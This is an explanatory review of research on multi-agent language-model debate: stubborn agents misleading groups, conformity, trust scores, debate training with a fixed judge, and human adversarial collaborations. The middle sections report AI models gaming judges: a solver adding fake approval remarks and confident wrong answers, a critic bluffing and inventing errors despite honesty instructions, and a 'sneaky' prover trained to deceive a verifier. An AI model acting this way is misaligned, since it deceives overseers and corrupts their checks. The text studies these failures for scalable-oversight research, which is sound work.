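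In the model, beliefs are averages of the original beliefs, so they can't lie outside the original range. Yet with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis moved more than 10 points outside that range in 77% of runs. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent keeps being pulled back toward a hidden belief, which may differ from its first answer. This departs less from the original theory than it seems to, since *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the fixed opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model as private and separate from what people express. Including the hidden belief clearly improved predictions for Llama, but not for Qwen3 32B, and it made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

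*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pull in groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. Each agent started with an assigned opinion. Stubbornness about that opinion explained almost nothing beyond what simple averaging did. Adding a pull towards a single opinion shared by all the agents cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The agents may have been drifting back to a view from their training, although the pull could also come from the prompts or from how the team measured opinions.

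If copies of one model are pulled towards a stubborn agent's mistake, adding more copies won't help, because they have the same weakness.

### What each protection costs

Abedini and colleagues tested three ways to protect a group. One was increasing its size from four agents to eight, which generally reduced the number misled but helped less when the stubborn agent was at the hub. Larger groups also need more computation. If every agent reads every other agent's message, a round involves 12 readings with four agents and 56 with eight.

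Prompting the ordinary agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive also helped, except with Ministral 3 14B, which remained easy to mislead. But stubborn agents find it harder to agree and to learn from each other. If the fixed agent in the three-agent example is right, a stubbornness of 0.6 leaves the other two giving the truth a probability of only 0.25. The experiment couldn't show this drawback because its stubborn agent was always wrong. The score also counted only right answers that the group lost, so agents that ignored each other would have scored perfectly.

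Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured both effects in groups of five GPT-4o agents. They prompted agents to think independently in the fifth of cases where an agent seemed most likely to copy a peer. Agents then replaced a right answer with a peer's wrong one less often (down 1.4 percentage points), but they also replaced a wrong answer with a peer's right one less often (down 2.1 points). Accuracy did not clearly change.

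The third protection adjusts trust in each agent to its record. The group's owner gives the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers, squares each agent's accuracy to get a trust score (80% becomes 0.64), and shows the scores beside the agents' messages. The others are told to rely on these scores rather than on a simple majority. The table shows the share of ordinary agents misled.

| Model | No scores | Warm-up scores | Warm-up scores, stubborn agent answers the warm-up correctly | Same, with later checks |
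|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Warm-up scores worked well against an agent that was always wrong, but they were far worse than no scores when the agent behaved well until the scores were final. The ordinary agents also seem to have given the top score too much weight. If four peers each scored 0.64 and backed the right answer, their total would be 2.56, compared with the stubborn agent's 1. Yet almost every ordinary agent ended up wrong with GPT-OSS 120B.

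The owner can keep checking answers on a random fifth of the later questions and update the scores. This undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no scores. The checks also require questions that resemble the real ones and have known answers, and an agent that lies only about a few important questions might still score well.

### Troublemakers and peacemakers

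Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied how agreeable all the agents were. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first even if that means disagreeing, to a "peacemaker" that tries to please the other agents even at the expense of the facts. A troublemaker may still change its answer in response to a good argument, so it isn't strictly a stubborn agent. The agents, copies of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, debated for five rounds on questions from CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge and reasoning.

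The team's main measure is the *disagreement collapse rate*. Among questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one is right, it is the share that do not end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. Without special prompts, the rate was 55–86% in pairs and 27–52% in groups of three. The highest figure, 86.36%, came from two copies of Llama on CommonsenseQA.

The name is somewhat misleading because the rate also counts questions on which the agents still disagree at the end, so a pair that never changed its answers would score 100%. A pair that settled every dispute by tossing a coin would score 50%. Accuracy fell much less than one might expect from the 86% rate, because the agents agreed from the start on most questions. The two copies of Llama together got 83.7% right, compared with 85.0% for one copy alone.

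Groups of peacemakers usually did worst, and groups that mixed peacemakers with troublemakers usually did best. Yao and colleagues think mixed groups disagree enough to expose mistakes but still include someone willing to accept a correction. For pairs, there is also a simpler explanation. Two peacemakers can both give way and swap answers, and two agents that hold firm can stay deadlocked, but a peacemaker paired with a troublemaker will tend to adopt the troublemaker's answer. This ends the dispute, and the final answer is correct if the troublemaker was right. But the troublemaker wasn't chosen for being right, so this pairing helps reliably only if right answers are easier to defend.

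When Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, two troublemakers did best, rather than a mix. The gains were also small. Accuracy in that pairing ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% across 81 combinations of prompts, compared with 81.0% without them, and the best of 81 results will look good partly by luck.

#### Why an agreeable judge did little harm

In another version, a judge chose between the debaters' answers. Changing the judge's prompt from the strictest to the most agreeable made little difference to accuracy. Yao and colleagues conclude that debates with a judge are resilient to sycophancy, but the judge's agreeableness could have little effect in this design, because the judge has only one answer to choose when the debaters agree and can't please both when they disagree. If 10% of questions are still disputed and the judge's accuracy on them falls from 60% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only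 one percentage point.

The judges weren't especially good at settling disputes either. With two debaters and no special prompts, they chose the wrong answer in 36–46% of disagreements where one debater was right, which gives a truth-tracking score of roughly 8 to 29 points.

### How many changes of mind are social

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers might have changed it anyway if asked to think again. To separate these two effects, Hao and colleagues used 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which their five GPT-4o agents disagreed. Each agent reconsidered the same first answer in three separate runs: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

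Agents changed their answer 37.0% of the time when working alone, 46.9% after seeing the other agents' answers, and 50.6% after also seeing their reasoning. The difference between the first two rates suggests that peer influence caused about a fifth of the changes agents made after seeing the others' answers.

Hao and colleagues also counted the agents that kept their answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. These were 29.3% of the agents that were stable alone, and their switches were 39% of all the changes made after seeing peers' answers. The 39% may overstate peers' influence, because some of these agents might have changed their answer if they had reconsidered alone a second time. The subtraction may understate it, because seeing a peer agree can stop an agent from making a change it would have made alone. So peers' answers probably caused between a fifth and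 two-fifths of the changes among the agents tested. The share could differ a lot for other models, since on MMLU-Pro DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Of the 960 social changes that Hao and colleagues identified, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. After adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's first answer, they found that agents adopted a right answer from a peer about 33% of the time and a wrong one about 24% of the time. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the rates were 40% and 32%, so the reasoning made them more willing to adopt a peer's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

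The number of peers on each side mattered much more. In a further test, the researchers varied how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 6% of the time when none did, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. A single correct peer therefore had little effect in one round when the other three agreed on a different answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) similarly reports that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

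Discussion did not make the group's majority vote more accurate than solitary reconsideration did. Across all 4,900 questions in the sample, the vote was 76.2% accurate before any reconsideration and 77.35% accurate after the agents reconsidered alone. It was also 77.35% accurate after they read each other's reasoning, which used 57% more text. Compared with solitary reconsideration, discussion corrected 107 of the group's answers and made another 107 wrong.

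Newer models may be harder to persuade. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had pairs of agents from different companies discuss survey questions on political and social issues. In some discussions, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. Agents facing this opposition expressed some disagreement in 76% of their replies, compared with 26% in ordinary discussions. But they changed their chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

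These agents had to resist only one opposing message, whereas Abedini and colleagues' agents faced ten rounds. The survey questions also have no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the agents were right to hold firm. But the result shows that a transcript full of disagreement is poor evidence that a dissenter has made anyone reconsider.

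## A critic rewarded for getting every answer rejected

The stubborn agents in these groups stuck to their answers because they were prompted to. Training can produce the same behaviour through reward. A model in training argues before the same judge many thousands of times, so it can find weaknesses in the judge that nobody would have thought to mention in a prompt.

### Training a checker against a liar

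An early experiment at OpenAI used a deceptive model to improve the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned reward for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. At the start of each round, the team trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.

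The verifier became harder to fool. When the team trained new liars against it, a verifier built with a hundredth of the liar's computing power resisted all of them after the initial round. Some liars could still beat a verifier built with a thousandth until round four. The mistakes in the sneaky solutions also became subtler. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful solutions over the rounds and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

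The helpful model wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions had become almost unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check.

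Retraining the verifier requires an answer key, because someone has to label which solutions are wrong. A developer with an answer key could reward right answers directly. The harder case is when the judge stays the same while the models arguing before it improve, and there is no answer key to correct the judge or the models.

### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published training experiments on this harder case. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Alice's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that go to her, and Bob's is the rest, so he gains from every rejection, even when the solution is correct. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team never retrains. It sees Alice's solution and Bob's critique but not their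 private reasoning.

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The team had the answers but used them only to measure the results. The judge can solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training starts slightly below that and soon overtakes the judge, though not by much.

After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible against Alice's solution, even if it is correct. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice's solutions improve.

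### A score for the judge

The team measures the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FN the number of right ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

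The score is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. It is 0 exactly when the judge's truth-tracking score is 0. Suppose Alice gives three judges 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 0.53 |
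| Fooled by Alice | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 71% | 0.15 |
| Fooled by Bob | 7 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 36% | 0.11 |

The judge fooled by Alice is still fairly accurate, but only because most of her solutions are right. Its MCC is nearly as low as that of the judge who rejects almost everything. MCC therefore reveals *judge hacking*, in which a model learns to win the judge's approval through the judge's errors, whichever player does it. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of judge hacking.

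### What the solver learned without a critic

When Alice argued alone, the judge voted for her more and more often, while her accuracy rose briefly and then declined. The judge's MCC fell steadily.

She had learned to add remarks to her solutions that read as if the judge or Bob had already approved the work. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. She also relied on confident language and unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

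In one problem, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9 to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. Alice noted that any combination of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed the secretary would always type letter 9 next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing several of the others. If *k* of letters 1 to 7 remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704. The judge repeated Alice's reasoning and accepted 128.

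Tricks like these also carry over to new problems. When the team used the true answers as the reward, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The difference was much smaller when the reward was the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If so, a model could learn a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

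Judges stronger than the solver can have the same trouble. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school problems with a fixed judge and no critic. In one solution, the model correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with almost five times as many parameters accepted it. In the worst result, a judge with one billion parameters went from accepting 62% of the solver's answers to accepting all of them, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 2%.

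Kenton and colleagues write that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the solver. Better judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, and in both comparisons Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner. But 12 pairings were too few to formally separate the effect of quality from the effect of the lead. Nearly all of these judges were also at least as capable as the solver, so the results provide little evidence about judges that are much weaker.

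### A small gain in accuracy and a judge that lasted

Adding Bob raised the best accuracy that Alice reached during training by about two percentage points.

| What determined Alice's reward | Alice's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how well this model could do with a perfect judge. That is 4.7 points better than training with the judge alone, and Bob recovers 2.1 of those points:

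(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is much less certain than it looks because both differences are small. The published intervals imply a range of roughly 15% to 75%. The real range is wider because the intervals treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, and because the team ran the training with true answers only once.

The judge's stability is more important. With Bob present, the judge's MCC stayed high for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. The 72.6% in the table is what a developer would get by stopping training at the right moment. A developer without an answer key can't identify that moment, because Alice's reward keeps rising after her accuracy has begun to fall. A developer who trained with Bob could stop late and lose little accuracy. Comparing peaks therefore makes training without a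 critic look better than it would be in practice.

The runs also differed in their training settings, which complicates this result. To keep training stable with two players, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of the training examples in each step taught Alice to solve problems. Slower learning would delay judge hacking even if Bob did nothing useful. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since Alice reached a higher peak with Bob than without him and then stayed near it. Training Alice alone at the lower learning rate would show how much of the stability comes from Bob.

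Other ways of protecting the judge failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, she learned faster how to fool it. When she had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then declined more quickly.

### Reward overrode the instructions

Bob's usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker", told him to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a failure of his role. Another version told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that she was right. By the end of training, Bob behaved the same way under both prompts. He often conceded early in training but rarely later. When he couldn't find a real mistake, he complained about skipped steps or ambiguous wording.

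The rewards explain why. Suppose Alice's solution is right. If Bob confirms it and she wins all eight votes, he gets nothing. If he raises a weak objection and she wins six, he gets 0.25. If he bluffs well enough to cost her two more votes, he gets 0.5. Training makes the bluff more likely regardless of any instructions about honesty in the prompt, so the reward is what made Bob stubborn. But the comparison rests on a partly automated reading of the transcripts, and only one of the four main debate runs used the version with instructions to attack.

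The team also told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. At first she complied, sometimes clumsily, as when she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Correct solutions were easier to get past the judge, so they earned more reward. This correction works only while the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. When Alice was given the same instruction but had a weakened judge and no opponent, her accuracy first rose and then fell as she learned to fool the judge.

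When the team told Bob to mislead the judge as well, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. This is unsurprising, because his reward favours inventing errors in correct solutions. The judge did worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without instructions to mislead.

Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to mislead people in earlier training might be harder to change than one that was only prompted to do so.

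### When the judge can't do the mathematics

In these main experiments, the judge could often work out the answer itself. To make it depend more on the debate, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The judge then did worst with Alice alone, better with Bob's critique, and best when Alice could also reply to Bob. With her reply, Alice came close to the accuracy she had reached with the full-strength judge and no reply. Replies had made no difference with the full-strength judge.

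This is some of the better evidence that rebuttal can help, since earlier experiments without training found little benefit from it. The arguments themselves were less encouraging. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question, and Alice answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it was shown her reply, which the team calls a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

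A separate experiment suggests that the judge's stubbornness limits what a critic can achieve. The team kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to reward Bob. He learned to tell whether her solution was right reasonably well when that was his task, but improved only slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge either sticks to its initial opinion or gives verdicts too erratic for Bob to learn from.

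### Why the critic needed a word limit

All of these results depend on limiting what Bob can write. In early runs with no limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was swayed by length. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong answers both earn Alice nothing, so her reward no longer distinguishes between them.

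The team therefore penalised Bob for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Training was similarly stable under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that some real errors are too subtle to explain in 150 words.

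Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he writes. He can tailor his objection to it, while she has to write a solution that withstands any objection. The team considers this partly useful because it forces her to be thoroughly convincing.

#### A similar experiment in which the critic won

Another team posted results from a similar experiment online in 2026. Their solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen3-30B. The solver's accuracy also rose during training in this experiment. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy was between that of a solver without a critic and that of a solver rewarded using the true answers.

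But when the critic had the last word in a longer exchange, the judge got much worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solver at first and attacked only in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often, with a sharp rise for Llama.

The solver kept improving even under such a judge. If the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 4% of wrong ones, right solutions still earn more reward on average. The training method compares each solution's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem, so the solver can keep learning from a poor judge as long as the judge's truth-tracking score stays above zero.

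Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, which Kenton's team thinks is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (more than 500 words). In the experiment by Kenton's team, which used more capable models, Alice and Bob both had plenty left to learn.

Problem difficulty could matter because it determines how often the critic has a real mistake to point out. If the solver is right 95% of the time, the critic can win honestly on only one problem in 20, compared with one in four if the solver is right 75% of the time. On the rest, it can win only by making false objections. This would be bad news for debate, because as solvers improve, more of the critic's reward has to come from bluffing.

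The word limit is a simpler explanation. The other team's critic could write several times as much as Bob, and Bob also fooled his judge when he had no limit. So the two experiments' results may conflict less than they seem to. Running the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques would help settle this.

It also isn't clear that the critic needs training. In Google DeepMind's early runs, untrained critics were no better than no critic, and the team concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. A small experiment posted online in 2026 suggests otherwise. For each of 10 coding questions, the most convincing of up to 20 solutions was selected. Without a critic, stronger selection convinced the judge more often but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect even when its critiques weren't selected for persuasiveness, and selecting the most persuasive critiques brought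 no statistically significant gain.

### Objections that a judge can check

Elasky and colleagues help explain when a judge benefits from a critic. They trained no models, and their critic, unlike Bob, could agree with an answer. Debate helped in only three of their five pairings. All their critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, as models often are. They solved 60–74% of the problems but scored 76–91% when classifying answers. This advantage therefore can't explain why only some judges benefited.

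The three successes differed in whether the critic classified answers better than the judge could from the answer alone. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score (an average of how well it identified right and wrong answers) compared with hearing only the solver, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Critic and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
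|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, mainly because that prompt improved the judge's results without a critic. The team can't say whether a good critic or a judge that checks matters more, because the two went together in all five pairings.

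*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the solver's code had to build a tree with *n* points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases and accepted the code. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the total can never be less than 2*n* − 1, so three points can't give a total of 3. The judge worked this out for itself, tried the example and rejected the code.

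In the other problem, the code failed when the input was zero, and the critic correctly said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the code handled zero as a special case, but the code contained no such case. The judge treated the critic's objection as one side's claim and never checked it against the code.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. Copying the critic would produce the same result, so the main evidence against copying is the high rates of checking. A judge can do quite well by copying a critic that is free to agree, but copying Bob, who is rewarded for objecting, would mean rejecting every answer. The judge therefore has to check Bob's claims.

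Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings, so a developer could save money by asking for a single critique, at least when labelling answers after training. Google DeepMind's results with the weakened judge suggest that replies may be more useful during training, when critics learn to bluff and the solver needs a chance to respond.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a sample of questions with known answers before relying on it. The developer would compare the critic's classifications with the judge's, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the objections.

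In mathematics problems like those Kenton and colleagues used, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound, which limits what even careful checking can show. If Bob finds a real gap in the reasoning, the judge still has to solve the problem to learn whether the gap changed the answer. Elasky and colleagues found in pilot mathematics debates that their models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, so a true objection was poor evidence that the answer was wrong. They plan to try marking schemes that score each step separately, which would give the judge smaller claims to check.

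## Opponents who agree beforehand what would settle the dispute

When Bob couldn't find a real mistake in Alice's solution, he complained about something else, and nobody had agreed in advance which complaints should count. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree limit the objections they can raise later by designing a test together and saying beforehand what each result would mean. They keep their own views, which they sincerely hold, unlike an appointed devil's advocate.

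### Three experiments about bank tellers

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes one such project, between Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about a well-known mistake. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and some of them estimate how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers. Others estimate how many are "bank tellers and feminists", and they give a higher number, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

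Kahneman thought people judge by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical one. Hertwig thought some people read "and" as adding the two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". They agreed to try the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which makes that reading unlikely. Kahneman predicted the mistake would remain, and Hertwig predicted it would disappear. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. After the first experiment, each side could propose one more.

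| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with one extra category to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's, with no extra category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's, with five extra categories to rank and estimate | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman. Hertwig then removed the extra category, and the mistake disappeared with the new phrase. When Kahneman added more categories, the mistake came back. Neither had expected this. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people don't always judge by resemblance, but they still disagreed about why the extra categories mattered. The categories may not fully explain the different results, because the third experiment used students from a different university.

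In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the mistake again in the Linda problem and no support for Hertwig's explanation, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

Mellers and colleagues also published rules for such projects, including some they wished they had followed. Before the first study, each side says which results would change its mind and how it would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it. The arbiter also settles disputes about the design, controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. This job is easier than judging a debate because the arbiter doesn't have to decide whose arguments are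 better.

### Two theories of consciousness

A neutral design matters most in fields where the choice of method can decide the result. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments on consciousness and could largely predict which theory each would support from its design alone, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

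In 2018, supporters of several theories of consciousness met to design fairer tests of them. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. *Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and places consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. The group couldn't find predictions that would separate a third family of theories from workspace theory, so they left that family for another project.

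*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports an experiment that tested both theories. Supporters of each theory agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral laboratories then collected and analysed the data without them. The laboratories showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for between half a second and a second and a half, and measured brain activity in three ways.

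Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The first burst occurred, but in the main analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Prefrontal activity revealed whether a person was seeing a face or an object, but little or nothing about which way it was facing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Some activity there lasted as long as the image, but the team found no lasting synchrony.

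Neither camp conceded. At the first public announcement in 2023, Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of workspace theory, suggested that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered. Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, thought that limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony. Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that when adversaries face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points". Later in 2023, many experts signed an open letter calling integrated information theory unscientific, as Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* recounts.

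The agreed test also let either side keep its theory after a failed prediction. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about brain regions because they couldn't directly test the mathematical or computational core of either theory, and they acknowledged that a theorist could keep the core and change the regions. The recorded predictions still help anyone judging the dispute, because they show that the explanations about wandering minds and limited sampling came after the results.

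### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a dispute that no experiment could settle quickly. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

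The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused their changes. At the end, the two groups' odds still differed by a factor of about 200. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause this gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They wanted most of these questions to have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants estimated that answering one of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

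The answer to a question can change both sides' forecasts without bringing them closer together. Suppose a worried forecaster would move from 20% to 26% if the evaluator found such abilities and to 6% if it didn't, while a sceptic would move from 0.12% to 0.75% or 0.05% in the same two cases. A positive finding would raise both forecasts, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 points to 25.

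The groups agreed more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. Both also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, so much of the dispute was about how fast AI would change the world. These forecasts date from spring 2023, before today's models existed, and both groups might answer differently now.

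### What opponents gain if nobody gives in

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) collects responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

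These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, some only under the right conditions.

An expert who refuses to concede may be arguing in good faith, and a judge can't treat persistence as a sign of either honesty or dishonesty. Tim Bayne, a philosopher at Monash University, argues in ScienceAlert that this stubbornness can help science, since nobody yet knows which approach to consciousness is right and it makes sense to pursue several.

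These projects may help most by showing what the two sides disagree about. Kahneman and Hertwig started with a question about the word "and" and ended with one about how people compare categories. This helps a judge if the new question is easier to test, but much less if the dispute turns out to rest on something like how quickly the world usually changes, one of the points on which the two groups of forecasters differed.

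### AI advisers who look for the crux

Language models, by contrast, seem to agree too easily. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by a team based mainly at the University of Chicago, tests *disagreement resolution*, a method that depends on the models' willingness to change their answers.

Two models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and states which model has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and reports how confident it is. They repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns. A weaker judge then reads their final positions and gives the verdict, and may overrule them even if they agree.

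One question asks which of five intermediate results is correct when making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using every number once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6. The crux is whether any complete solution has 6 as an intermediate result. In a debate on this question, GPT-4o had to defend 6 to the end. In the last round it still offered 3 × 7 + 3, although Claude had already pointed out that this leaves out a 7. The judge chose the right answer both after the debate and after disagreement resolution.

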